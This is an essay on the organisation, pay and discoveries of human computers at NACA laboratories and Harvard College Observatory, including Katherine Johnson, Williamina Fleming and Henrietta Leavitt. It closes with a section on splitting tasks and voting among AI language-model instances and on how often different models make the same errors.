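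Grier interviewed two former computers from Ames, NACA's laboratory in California, for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Human Computers* (2005). Ruth Van Marter Wick, who worked there from 1942 to 1945, said that most of the people who opened Ames had come from Langley. Neither she nor Marcie Smith, who started in 1950, recognized the journal on mathematical tables that Grier asked about. Smith did know the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, so the New York mathematicians' work eventually reached Ames.

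### The 1942 memorandum

There is better evidence that another organization wanted to copy Langley. On April 27, 1942, R. H. Cramer, the Curtiss aircraft company's representative at Langley, wrote to a Curtiss personnel manager about how the company might set up a similar computing office. Cramer was an outsider describing NACA's office to his own employer, although Physics Today calls the document an internal memo.

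Cramer reported that the engineers admitted the computers worked "more rapidly and accurately than they would". McLennan and Gainer add that the computers could do more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day. If that compares one person with another, the computer was at least twice as fast. But the comparison is with "an engineer alone", so several computers could have been sharing the work.

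The historians who quote the memorandum give no timings or error counts from it. The engineers, who felt that repetitive calculation wasted their training, also had a reason to praise the computers. Still, the claim is plausible, since a person who read films every day would get faster at it. Cramer compared computers with engineers, so his remark doesn't show whether the central pool worked better than the groups in the wind tunnels.

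The pay figures are more certain. Cramer reported salaries of $1,440 and $1,620 a year, which Smithsonian magazine says were low but higher than those of secretaries and typists. Civil service pay for computers ranged from $1,440 for a junior to $3,200 for a chief. Former computers recalled that Langley often hired similarly qualified men as junior engineers, who started at $2,600.

A junior computer cost 55 percent as much as a junior engineer. If she worked twice as fast, each calculation cost about 28 percent as much. Part of the saving came from classifying women as "subprofessionals", and Langley often paid them less than men with the same education. Babbage would instead have explained the saving by the lower skill the work required.

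The women had few better job options. Rowena Becker had earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina before she joined Langley in 1942. Cramer noted that many of the computers were former high school teachers, that their average age was probably near 21, and that they could keep their jobs after they married. Some were the wives of Langley engineers.

### How a request moved through each arrangement

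Between 1941 and 1945 Langley's total staff grew from 940 to 3,220. The laboratory kept the central pool but also set up computing sections in its main wind tunnels and research divisions. Some computers worked for a single engineer. At Ames, each tunnel had its own section under a head computer, who reported to the engineer in charge of the tunnel.

| Step | Central pool | Section at a wind tunnel |
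|---|---|---|
| Request | An engineer sends data and instructions to the supervisor | An engineer gives them to the head computer |
| Assignment | The supervisor chooses from computers who serve many groups | The head computer chooses from perhaps 10 to 15 people |
| Questions | The computer has to contact another group | The computer can ask the people running the test |
| Checking | Somebody in the pool checks the results | The head computer checks the results |
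| Return | The results go back to the engineer's group | The engineer is nearby and can ask for changes |

The pool made it easier to keep everyone busy. Suppose three tunnels have twelve computers between them, and each test takes 96 hours of work that any number of people can share. The table shows how long the engineers wait if everyone works an eight-hour day and the pool handles one test at a time.

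| Who does the work | One tunnel has a test | All three tunnels have a test |
|---|---|---|
| Four computers at each tunnel | 3 days | 3 days for each |
| Pool of twelve, equally fast | 1 day | 1, 2 and 3 days |
| Pool of twelve, taking 50 percent longer | 1½ days | 1½, 3 and 4½ days |

If the pool's computers know the work as well as the tunnel's own staff, nobody waits longer by using the pool. But if unfamiliar instruments and corrections make each job take half again as long, the pool loses its advantage when all the tunnels are busy. The average wait is then three days either way, but with the pool one engineer waits four and a half. Langley ran shifts around the clock during the war, so probably few of the tunnels' computers were idle.

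Tunnel sections handled small requests better than a central pool did. An engineer who wanted a 20-minute calculation before changing a model could ask a computer nearby to set her films aside and do it. In a pool, a supervisor had to decide whether his request was more urgent than everybody else's. If a design went through 20 changes and each request waited a day, the engineer would lose four working weeks.

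A central office could shorten the wait for results by working while the wind tunnels ran. NASA's *NACA Computer at the Lewis Flight Propulsion Laboratory* describes a computing section at another NACA laboratory whose members often worked overnight, when most of the tests ran.

### What the Ames computers knew

Van Marter Wick's section at Ames grew from eight or nine computers when she arrived to about 20 when she left. The measurements came on long rolls of tape. She read each figure, multiplied it by a factor that depended on whether the engineers wanted lift or drag, and wrote down the result without putting down her pencil. She compared the work to using an adding machine in a bank.

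Some engineers took the computers down to the tunnel to watch tests that were not too secret. The engineers explained which airplane the model represented and what the numbers measured. Van Marter Wick said this made the work more interesting. She also said that with experience she could tell when an answer was wrong and go back to check it.

In her worst experience, Van Marter Wick spent two or three weeks working through boxes of material she did not understand before the engineer came in laughing and told her that he had made a mistake near the beginning, so everything was wrong. The head computer could check the arithmetic but could not catch an error in the engineer's instructions, and a pool would have had the same problem. If the engineer had explained what results to expect, Van Marter Wick might have noticed much sooner.

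Computers inside engineering groups did not always get such explanations. As the war went on, some of the newer recruits just received tapes, worked through them all day and, according to Van Marter Wick, often did not care what they meant. The head computer gave the harder jobs to the people she considered best, which left the routine tapes to the others.

Smith described another way to catch an engineer's mistake, which was for computers to first run a test case whose answer they already knew. A planner had to find a suitable case, but the pool could use one as easily as a tunnel section could.

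Neither Langley nor Ames seems to have timed the same job in both arrangements or compared the errors, so the evidence that embedded computers understood more is testimony. Van Marter Wick gave hers 60 years after she left. Changes in equipment would also have made a simple comparison of output misleading. Van Marter Wick recalled that an hour's work took about half an hour after her office replaced its Burroughs calculators with Marchants.

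Most of the testimony from Langley also probably underrepresents women who disliked the work and left early. The catalogue of the *Beverly E. Golemba papers* names 13 people whom Golemba interviewed for a 1994 manuscript on the women computers, including Vera Huckel and Helen Willey, who both stayed for decades. At Ames, Smith stayed for 43 years and said she never had a boring day, while Van Marter Wick, who left after less than three, called the work "mind deadening". Their jobs also differed, since Smith soon moved from checking calculations by hand to programming.

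Long service was especially valuable in a tunnel section, where a computer could get to know one set of instruments. Margaret Hurt worked at Langley's 16-foot tunnel for 30 years. Willey edited a handbook on processing data from the eight-foot transonic tunnel. New computers could learn from it some of what they would previously have learned by sitting next to an experienced colleague.

### The West Area pool

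Langley's Black computers could not choose between a central pool and an engineering group on equal terms with white computers. In 1941 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to hire without regard to race, and the growing laboratory needed more computers. Petzold (2016), in *Reading Margot Lee Shetterly's "Hidden Figures"*, cites Shetterly's account of the first five Black women, who started in 1943. Their segregated office was known as West Area Computing.

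The Black computers in West Computing did the same work as the white computers, but had to use separate cafeteria tables and toilets. Miriam Mann had a chemistry degree, yet she had to take a chemistry course before starting, as Langley required of all its Black computers. Another woman accepted a job in the chemistry division, but Langley put her in West Computing because the division did not employ Black people in that position.

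West Computing took in requests like any other central pool and also lent people to engineering groups that needed temporary help. At first it had white supervisors. In 1949 NACA put Dorothy Vaughan in charge, making her the agency's first Black supervisor, according to e-WV, the online West Virginia encyclopedia. Physics Today says Langley had originally offered her $2,000 a year, more than the lowest computer grade paid but $600 less than a junior engineer's starting salary.

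According to NASA, engineers asked Vaughan to recommend people for particular projects and often wanted her to do difficult calculations herself. A pool supervisor could recommend people because she saw how each computer handled work from different groups. Vaughan also argued for raises and promotions, sometimes on behalf of white computers in other offices.

The pool gave a few women a chance to manage others, but it had only one supervisor's job for many computers. Someone who wanted to do research usually had to leave the pool. For a Black computer, leaving could depend on whether an engineering group asked for temporary help, whether Vaughan recommended her, and whether the group's head agreed to keep her.

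### Katherine Johnson leaves the pool

Katherine Johnson joined West Computing in the summer of 1953. Two weeks later Vaughan sent her to the Maneuver Loads Branch of the Flight Research Division, which studied the forces on aircraft in flight. The assignment was temporary, but the division never sent her back.

Shortform's *Hidden Figures’ Katherine Johnson*, a summary of Shetterly's book, says Vaughan told the division's head, Henry Pearson, to either give Johnson a raise and a permanent job or return her to the pool. If this is right, belonging to the pool helped Johnson leave it on better terms, because Vaughan could threaten to take back a computer the engineers wanted.

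Johnson spent four years analyzing flight-test data and helped investigate a plane crash caused by turbulence in another aircraft's wake. She could now see how engineers used her results, and she could question their methods. Barry says Johnson "pushed the engineers she was working with" and suggested other ways to solve problems. She also asked to attend editorial meetings, which no woman there had done before, according to NASA.

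Johnson took longer to gain authorship. She and the engineer Ted Skopinski wrote a report on how to calculate an orbital flight that would land at a chosen place. In an interview quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Johnson, Katherine Coleman Goble*, she recalled that Pearson kept pressing Skopinski, who wanted to leave for Houston, to finish it. Skopinski answered that Johnson should finish it because she had done most of the work.

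collectSPACE (2020), a space history site, dates the report to 1960 and says it was the first in the division to credit a woman as an author. Johnson had worked among the engineers for seven years by then. By her account, it also took a colleague's departure and his willingness to say who had done the work.

McLennan and Gainer found that a number of computers had coauthored reports, although Smithsonian magazine says that computers' names never appeared on them. Physics Today calls Johnson one of the few computers who were named. None of these sources gives a count of the reports or compares the pool with the engineering groups, so Johnson's career shows that a computer in an engineering group could become an author, but not how much more likely this was than in the pool.

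Johnson later calculated trajectories for the first American crewed spaceflights. Before his orbital flight, John Glenn asked that she check the results from an electronic computer. In 1967 she wrote a report with two others on how astronauts could navigate between the Earth and the Moon if automatic guidance failed.

Sex remained a barrier even after Langley closed its segregated pool. Christine Darden already knew how to program when she arrived as a computer in 1967. She spent five years computing and programming without a promotion before she transferred to sonic boom research and became an engineer. At Ames, Smith felt that the men in her group treated her as an equal within six months. She thought this was partly because they knew she would never compete with them for the top job.

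### Closing one pool and building another

Langley dissolved West Computing on May 5, 1958, several months before NACA became NASA. Thompson (1958), in *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson Regarding the Dissolution of Computers Unit*, lists ten women and their new jobs. Nine went to research branches or wind tunnel sections, and only Vaughan went to a computing branch. Smithsonian magazine later wrote that the West Computers joined the new Analysis and Computation Division, which fits Vaughan much better than the other nine.

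The change ended a segregated office and moved most of its remaining members closer to the research. Because of it, Vaughan also lost her position as a supervisor. She became an expert in the programming language Fortran and helped other women learn to program, but did not return to management.

Electronic computers meanwhile created a new reason to centralize. Ames formed a digital computing organization in the 1950s and trained many of the women from the wind tunnel sections as programmers. Smith recalled that some of them preferred to stay with their engineering groups and wrote programs there, while the machines remained in the central facility. She and her colleagues then had to set common standards so that everyone's programs could run on the same machines.

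## From sorting stars to discovery at Harvard College Observatory

Katherine Johnson did her best-known work after leaving Langley's segregated pool, but several computers at Harvard College Observatory made important discoveries while still on the computing staff. The observatory hired its first women assistants in 1875. In 1881 its director, Edward Pickering, began hiring women to study photographs of the sky, according to *Women Astronomical Computers at the Harvard College Observatory*, a history from Harvard Plate Stacks, the archive that keeps the photographs. These women had to judge what they saw on glass photographs of stars, whereas Gertrude Blanch's computers in New York received numbers and a worksheet.

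### From plate to catalogue

Astronomers exposed the glass plates in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and from 1889 also in Peru, where they could photograph the southern sky. On some plates each star was a dot, and a computer estimated its brightness by comparing it with other stars. On others, a prism in the telescope spread each star's light into a small band called a spectrum, crossed by dark or bright lines at particular wavelengths. One plate could hold more than a thousand spectra.

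Many computers worked in pairs, with one examining the plate and calling out what she saw while the other wrote it down, according to the National Trust for Historic Preservation (2020). They initialed the plate's paper jacket to show who had worked on it.

Williamina Fleming ran this work for most of Pickering's time as director. She had been a pupil-teacher in Scotland. Her husband left her while she was pregnant, soon after they emigrated, and she found work as a maid in Pickering's house. She joined the observatory full-time in 1881. *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (McEachern and Friedrich, 2024) reconstructs her work from her logbooks and a journal she kept in 1900. In an 1897 letter, Pickering listed the steps for an unusual object. Fleming measured its position and any change in its brightness, identified the lines in its spectrum, classified it and checked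 whether it was already in a catalogue.

Fleming also hired the computers, organized their work, and edited and proofread the observatory's *Annals*. According to *Williamina Fleming* (Friedrich and McEachern, 2026), eight volumes appeared under the first three directors and nearly 100 under Pickering.

Pickering wanted an observatory "as carefully organized and administered as a railroad", and he recommended saving money by hiring unskilled workers and supervising them carefully. But in 1882 he had written that graduates of women's colleges often had "abundant training to make excellent observers" (quoted in *Stellar Variability in Ground-Based Photometric Surveys*, 2023). At least four of the 13 women in a staff photograph from about 1910 had college degrees.

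By 1893 women held 17 of the 40 assistants' jobs. Computers typically earned 25 cents an hour. Fleming's salary in 1900 was $1,500 a year, and she complained in her journal that some of the male assistants received $2,500. She earned 60 percent of what those men did, though she often worked nine hours a day. The American Institute of Physics guide *Harvard College Observatory* puts the men's hourly pay at nearly five times the women's. That ratio fits the ordinary computers, who would have made about $550 a year working seven hours a day, six days a week.

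### Three stars a minute

Fleming sorted spectra by appearance into classes lettered from A to N. She later used O for a rare and striking group and Q for stars that did not fit any other class. Annie Jump Cannon, a Wellesley graduate, simplified the system. She dropped letters such as C, D and E because better photographs did not confirm the differences they were meant to mark, and she arranged most of the remaining stars in the order O, B, A, F, G, K, M, with digits for the steps between letters.

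Cannon described Fleming's classification as "purely empirical", with no attempt to express temperature. Yet the new order ran from the hottest stars to the coolest. Astronomers did not understand why until the 1920s, after Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin had worked out how temperature changes the spectral lines.

The main product was the Henry Draper Catalogue, which Anna Draper paid for in memory of her husband. It lists the spectral class, brightness and position of 225,300 stars. According to the reference site daviddarling.info, Cannon classified every one of them herself. According to MacTutor, she classified more than three stars a minute. At three a minute, the whole catalogue would have taken her about 1,250 hours, or 180 seven-hour days.

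Cannon took from 1911 to 1915 to classify the stars. National Women's History Museum's *Annie Jump Cannon* credits her with 5,000 stars a month, which would have taken only 28 hours at her top speed. She presumably spent the rest of her time finding and identifying the stars on the plates and caring for the collection, since she became its curator in 1911. For part of this period an assistant, Marion Whyte, recorded for her. Checking and arranging the results then took until 1924, about twice as long as the classifying.

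Cannon could classify the same star again later and give the same answer. Repeating the classification was a good check on slips, but it could not reveal a habit, such as always putting borderline stars in the cooler class. One consistent habit does less harm to a catalogue than ten classifiers' different habits, because readers mainly use the classes to compare stars.

### Fleming's peculiar stars

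Astronomers had usually found variable stars, whose brightness changes, by comparing the same star on many plates. In 1881 Pickering suspected that a star was variable based on its spectrum alone, and Fleming turned this into a method. Some red stars have bright hydrogen lines where most stars have dark ones. Fleming reported in 1907 that every star she had found with this kind of spectrum had proved to be variable. She could therefore pick out a likely variable from a single plate. She found 125 of her more than 300 variables this way.

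Fleming called any star that did not fit the established classes "peculiar" and recorded how it differed. On October 29, 1896, she measured a plate of the southern star Zeta Puppis and wrote down six lines that matched no known element. Four days later Pickering announced them in an observatory circular. He listed the star among those "found by Mrs. Fleming in her regular examination" of the photographs and suggested that the lines came from an unknown element.

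In 1897 he changed his mind because he had found a formula that linked them to hydrogen. The Swiss teacher Johann Balmer had shown that hydrogen's visible lines have the wavelengths 3645m²/(m² − 4), in angstroms (ten-billionths of a meter), where m is 3, 4, 5 and so on. Writing m as n/2 turns this into 3645n²/(n² − 16). Even values of n give hydrogen's known lines, and odd values come close to five of the six wavelengths in Fleming's logbook:

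| n | Fleming's measurement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4505 | 4542 |
| 11 | 4203 | 4200 |
| 13 | 4028 | 4026 |
| 15 | 3923 | 3924 |
| 17 | 3857 | 3859 |
| 19 | 3814 | 3814 |

The poor match is for a line that Pickering described as very faint.

In 1913 the physicist Niels Bohr attributed the lines, which had been mistaken for hydrogen's, to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. Such an atom resembles hydrogen but has twice the charge in its nucleus. In Bohr's model, its nth energy level matches hydrogen's level n/2, so it can produce lines at odd values of n, where hydrogen has none. Laboratory measurements supported him, and the result helped persuade physicists to take his model seriously. The lines became known as the Pickering series, although Pickering had credited Fleming in print.

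### Leavitt's 25 variables

Henrietta Leavitt measured the brightness of stars and searched for variables. To find them, she could lay a negative from one night over a positive from another. A star that had not changed appeared as a black dot on a white dot of the same size, while a variable's dots did not match. MacTutor credits her with discovering 2,400 variables, about as many as astronomers had known before. A Princeton astronomer who could not keep up with her lists called her a "star fiend" in a letter to Pickering.

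In 1908 the *Annals* published Henrietta Leavitt's list of 1,777 variable stars in the Magellanic Clouds, two groups of stars visible from the southern hemisphere. She had worked out the period, the time from one peak in brightness to the next, for only 16 of them, all in the Small Cloud. She wrote that it was "worthy of notice" that the brighter ones had the longer periods.

Finding a period took many plates. Leavitt's notebook has a row for each plate and a column for each star, with the star's brightness on that plate entered in each cell. Observers had photographed the 16 stars about 41 times each between 1889 and 1906, usually with many cycles between one plate and the next. To test a possible period, an astronomer can calculate how far through its cycle the star was on each plate and plot its brightness against that position in the cycle. If the period is right, observations from different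 years fall on one curve.

Breuval, Huang and Riess (2025), in *The Legacy of Henrietta Leavitt*, compared her results with modern measurements. For 19 of the 25 stars she eventually used, her periods were within about 0.01 day of the modern ones on average. One of her least accurate periods was 1.76 days, for a star whose period is 1.87 days. That error hardly affected her conclusion, since by her own figures it corresponds to a difference in brightness of about 5 percent.

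Leavitt waited four years before drawing a general conclusion, because she thought 16 stars were too few. Majaess (2026), in *Henrietta Leavitt's classical Cepheid relation*, finds that the 16 lay very close to a straight line when he plotted brightness against the logarithm of the period, with a correlation of −0.98. Her caution was reasonable, because she had periods for fewer than 2 percent of the Small Cloud's 969 listed variables and could not know whether the others were of the same kind. Majaess estimates that about 90 percent of them were.

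She presented 25 stars in a March 1912 circular, Leavitt and Pickering's *Periods of 25 Variable Stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud*. Five of them show the pattern. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a smaller number means a brighter star and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. The magnitudes below are modern ones, corrected for dust.

| Star | Leavitt's period in days | Modern period in days | Modern magnitude |
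|---|---|---|---|
| HV 1505 | 1.253 | 1.251 | 15.96 |
| HV 1425 | 4.547 | 4.547 | 14.38 |
| HV 818 | 10.336 | 10.333 | 13.29 |
| HV 823 | 31.940 | 31.928 | 11.37 |
| HV 821 | 127.000 | 128.197 | 9.32 |

The pattern was visible because all these stars are at nearly the same distance from the earth. A star can look faint because it gives off little light or because it is far away, but within one cloud, differences in distance have little effect. If HV 823 were ten times as far away as the others, it would look 100 times fainter and have a magnitude of 16.37. It would then be the faintest star in the table despite having the second-longest period. Such mismatches are common among the Milky Way's variables, which are at many different distances.

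Leavitt's measurements had a systematic error. Her stars brighten by about 2.03 magnitudes for every tenfold increase in period, but Breuval and colleagues expected about 2.55 for her kind of plate. Photographic plates compress the range between very bright and very faint stars, and crowding by other stars also made the faintest variables look too bright. Because these effects changed gradually with brightness, they altered the slope of the line relating brightness to period without scattering the points much. Measuring the same plates again would probably have given the same slope.

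### From a period to a distance

Leavitt's relation gave only relative brightness. To calculate distances from it, astronomers needed to know how much light at least a few of these stars, now called Cepheids, actually gave off. The Danish astronomer Ejnar Hertzsprung worked this out in 1913. *On Cepheid distances in the H0 measurement* (2024) explains that he estimated the distances of some Milky Way Cepheids from their apparent drift, which the sun's motion makes larger for nearer stars.

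In *The Unsettled Number* (2023), Hertzsprung's result appears as M = −0.6 − 2.1 log P. Here P is the period in days, and M is the magnitude the star would have at a distance of 10 parsecs, or about 33 light-years. If its magnitude in the sky is m, then:

distance in parsecs = 10 × 10^((m − M)/5)

Suppose a Cepheid has a period of 10 days and a magnitude of 12.3. The logarithm of 10 is 1, so M is −2.7 and m − M is 15. The distance is 10 × 10³, or 10,000 parsecs. If another 10-day Cepheid has a magnitude of 17.3, it looks 100 times fainter and is therefore ten times as far away, at 100,000 parsecs.

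An error in the calibration would change every distance by the same factor. In 1924 Edwin Hubble used Cepheids to show that the Andromeda nebula was a galaxy outside the Milky Way. His distances were too small by a factor of about seven, largely because he had confused different types of Cepheid. But because he had underestimated them all by about the same factor, he could still show in 1929 that more distant galaxies were moving away faster.

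Leavitt took no part in this. *The Unsettled Number* says she did not go on to work on distances because her job was limited to measuring brightness. She died in 1921, before Hubble's discoveries.

### Maury's sharp lines

Antonia Maury, Henry Draper's niece, studied the spectra of bright stars and devised a more intricate system than Fleming's. She recorded how the lines in a spectrum looked as well as which lines it contained. She used the letter c to mark stars whose lines were unusually narrow and sharp.

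Pickering resisted the extra detail, probably partly because it slowed the work. He wanted to classify hundreds of thousands of stars, and judging the width of each line takes longer than recognizing a pattern. The small spectra on the survey plates also showed less detail than the larger ones Maury used. But the astronomer Dorrit Hoffleit, whom the American Association of Variable Star Observers (AAVSO) quotes, thought in 1994 that Pickering could see the differences perfectly well and was "miffed" about who had found them.

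Maury and Pickering also disagreed about credit. After she left the observatory, he pressed her to finish the work or hand it over. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Antonia Maury*, she refused to let others take it without clear acknowledgment that it was hers. When the catalogue appeared in 1897, it was the first volume of the *Annals* credited to a woman, as Harvard Plate Stacks' *Antonia Maury* notes. Linda Hall Library's *Antonia Maury* adds that her name was above Pickering's on the title page. In the 1890 catalogue, Pickering had thanked Fleming only in the preface.

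Hertzsprung realized that Maury's c stars gave off far more light than other stars of the same color. They are giants, and the low pressure in their thin outer layers keeps their spectral lines narrow. Fleming and Cannon's letters indicated a star's temperature, while Maury's mark helped show its size. In a letter to Pickering on July 22, 1908, quoted by Today in Science History, Hertzsprung compared ignoring the mark to a zoologist learning to tell whales from fish and still "classifying them together".

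Astronomers added Maury's c to the official classification in 1922, 25 years after she published it. She received the Annie Jump Cannon Prize for her system and catalogue in 1943, according to Project Continua's *Antonia Maury*.

### Who got to make discoveries

Fleming, Leavitt and Maury all worked directly with the plates, and a quarrel in 1897 shows how much this mattered. Plates began to arrive from Peru with the variable stars already marked, because the assistants there had learned which spectra to look for. Fleming complained that the assistants were taking credit for discoveries while she still did most of the work. Solon Bailey, who ran the Peruvian station, defended his staff. He thought making a first-class plate took more ability than "the mere picking up of new objects" by well-known signs, and that nobody credited them for the plates.

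Bailey was right that finding a known type of object had become routine. Fleming had done the harder part by working out which signs to look for. She also caught objects that others overlooked. According to Pickering, the assistants in Peru missed about half of the peculiar ones.

Long experience with the plates must have helped Fleming do this, but it was not enough by itself. Evelyn Leland worked as a computer from 1889 to 1925, and Florence Cushman started in 1888, yet neither is famous for a discovery. The women who are famous were also free to record things their task did not strictly require. Fleming could call a star peculiar, Leavitt could add a remark below a table, and Maury could invent a new mark. On a form with a fixed list of classes, these observations would have been lost.

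Someone also had to interpret the observations. Hertzsprung used Leavitt's relation within a year of the 1912 circular, but he wrote to Pickering about Maury's c stars eleven years after her catalogue appeared. Bohr explained Fleming's lines seventeen years after she found them. Neither man worked at the observatory, so the discoveries depended on Harvard publishing odd details that it could not yet explain.

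Very few of the computers are known for discoveries. Cambridge Day's *Pandemic provided impetus to preserve a legacy* (2023) puts the number of women who worked there at more than 200, but most histories name only four or five. Others certainly made discoveries too. Ida Woods, for example, won a medal in 1920 for finding new stars on plates of the Milky Way. The surviving records also make it hard to give credit fairly. In The World's *A team of women is unearthing the forgotten legacy of Harvard's women* (2017), the curator of the plates said she had still not identified the person who signed as M.E.M.

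Even a computer who received credit usually shared it with the director. MacTutor's *Cannon's Second Catalogue of Variable Stars* shows that Cannon's 1907 catalogue appeared as her work "under the direction of" Pickering. Pickering decided what the computers worked on, and Payne-Gaposchkin later wrote that he chose them "to work, not to think".

The observatory's routine made the discoveries possible. Leavitt needed seventeen years of plates of the same stars, and nobody would have taken them to test an idea that did not yet exist. But the routine does not explain why she noticed the pattern, and it left her no time to pursue it. Harvard employed some very able people on routine work and benefited when they went beyond it.

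Fleming's journal supports this view. In March 1900 she wrote that life would be "a most beautiful dream" if she could go on looking for new stars and studying their spectra, but that she had to put this aside to prepare other people's work for publication. After her death in 1911, Pickering praised her as an administrator and acknowledged that the job he had given her had been "seriously interfering with her scientific work".

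## Splitting and checking work among many AI instances

Researchers have tried the computing offices' two main methods, splitting work into small steps and repeating calculations, with AI language models. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used both methods to take AI instances through more than a million steps, each dependent on the one before.

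### A million moves

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller toward the top. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99 percent of its moves right would go wrong after about 100 moves. When earlier researchers asked for the whole list of moves at once, models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

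In the new experiment, each instance made only one move. Its instructions contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a two-part procedure. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the instance had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. With two disks, the small disk goes to the second peg, the large disk goes to the third, and then the small disk goes to the third as well. The instance wrote down its move and the new position, and both went into the next instance's instructions, much as a worksheet passed between the groups on Gertrude Blanch's floor.

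Several instances answered each step separately, and the system collected votes until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If an instance is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, then with a required lead of k votes, the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. This is because swapping every vote in a series that the right answer wins gives a series that the wrong answer wins. The first series has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, and this ratio is the same for every such pair.

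The model in the experiment made roughly one mistake in 1,000 moves, so each additional vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by 999:

| Required lead | Odds that the right answer wins a step | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 to 1 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About a million to 1 | 35% |
| 3 | About a billion to 1 | 99.9% |

The first three answers nearly always agree, so a lead of three requires few extra answers, and the whole puzzle needs a little over three million. Voting would be much less useful if each instance made many moves. At the same accuracy per move, an instance that made 10,000 moves in a row would get them all right only about once in 22,000 attempts, so the system would rarely find two correct answers that matched.

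The system solved the puzzle without a mistake, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. But the researchers had put the correct procedure in every instance's instructions and decided what counted as a step. They could also measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the right answer to every step. As they acknowledge, a person could write a program to solve the puzzle. The experiment therefore tested whether instances could carry out a plan, as de Prony's computers did, but not whether they could do the work of his mathematicians.

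In a smaller experiment, the same team let instances decide how to split a multiplication. With enough votes, the system multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers about 95 percent of the time. The instances did some planning, although people worked out how to split multiplication long ago.

### The step that took 18 votes

The odds in the table assume that instances make mistakes independently. The researchers first checked this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times. This was weak evidence of independence, because with one mistake per 1,000 steps, independent runs would both get the same step wrong only 0.01 times on average in a test of that size. Even if shared errors were 50 times as common as that, the test would probably have found none.

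Correlated errors appeared in the full run. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps, but this happened considerably more often. The researchers reduced the number of these shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long. Long answers were wrong about 10 percent of the time, often because the model had become confused and kept contradicting itself.

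Step 10,241 was still difficult. The instructions listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with 14 and ended with 2. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Several instances read the first number as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto disk 14 instead. The right answer won after 18 votes, partly by luck, because the instances that made this mistake wrote the resulting position in two different ways and the system counted these as separate answers. If most instances had misread the list and written the same position, the vote would have chosen the wrong move.

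### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a different model for each vote doesn't fully solve this problem, because different models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in two large collections of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer. The average was 60 percent for the 71 models in one collection, compared with 33 percent if the models had chosen at random. For the 349 models in the other, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent.

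When models erred, those from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Strong models get the easier questions right, so a larger share of their remaining errors may be on questions with one tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because if two strong models both gave the correct answer and the key was wrong, the researchers would have counted a shared error.

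*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. This was about the same as the correlation between different versions of Google's Gemini, 0.40. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07.

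People seem to differ from one another more than AI models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every cautious forecaster wrong in the same direction.

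When every model gets a question wrong, a vote can't pick the correct answer because no model proposed it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Still, if each model had independently got half the problems wrong, all 67 would practically never have failed together. Some of the problems may have been very hard, like the hard values in the earlier model of shared errors, but a vote would fail on them regardless of the cause.

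Voting can also lose correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models and found that the majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The paper attributes the loss to shared errors, since the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Another possible reason is that the weaker models outvoted the strongest one.

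### Why copies of one model are a harder case

Two people who follow the same worksheet share its mistakes, but they differ in schooling, habits and lapses of attention. One may confuse 6 and 8 while the other forgets to carry. Copies of a model have the same training and the same weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. If they also receive the same instructions, they differ only in the random choices the system makes while writing an answer, so every copy has the same chance of giving each possible answer.

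Asking more copies of a model the same question shows which answer it gives most often. Suppose it gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The majority answer then has a 35 percent chance of being right with three copies, 25 percent with 11, and only 2 percent with 101.

This happens on real questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with votes among 64 answers on difficult science questions. For the small models it tested, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on most of the questions.

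Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked Qwen3 models each question eight times and measured how often two wrong answers matched. With reasoning turned on, these models work through a problem at length before answering; with it off, they answer more directly. On mathematics problems without answer options, two wrong answers matched about half the time with reasoning on and 30 to 38 percent of the time with it off. On science questions with four options, they matched 74 to 77 percent of the time with reasoning on and 61 to 65 percent with it off.

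So reasoning made the errors more alike, but it also made the models right more often, which left fewer problems for a vote to decide. On the mathematics problems the two effects roughly cancelled out, and eight votes removed about a quarter of the errors that single answers made, whether or not the models reasoned first. Voting among copies is still useful against random slips, as in the million-move puzzle.

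A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a group is worth. If N answers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then:

effective votes = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

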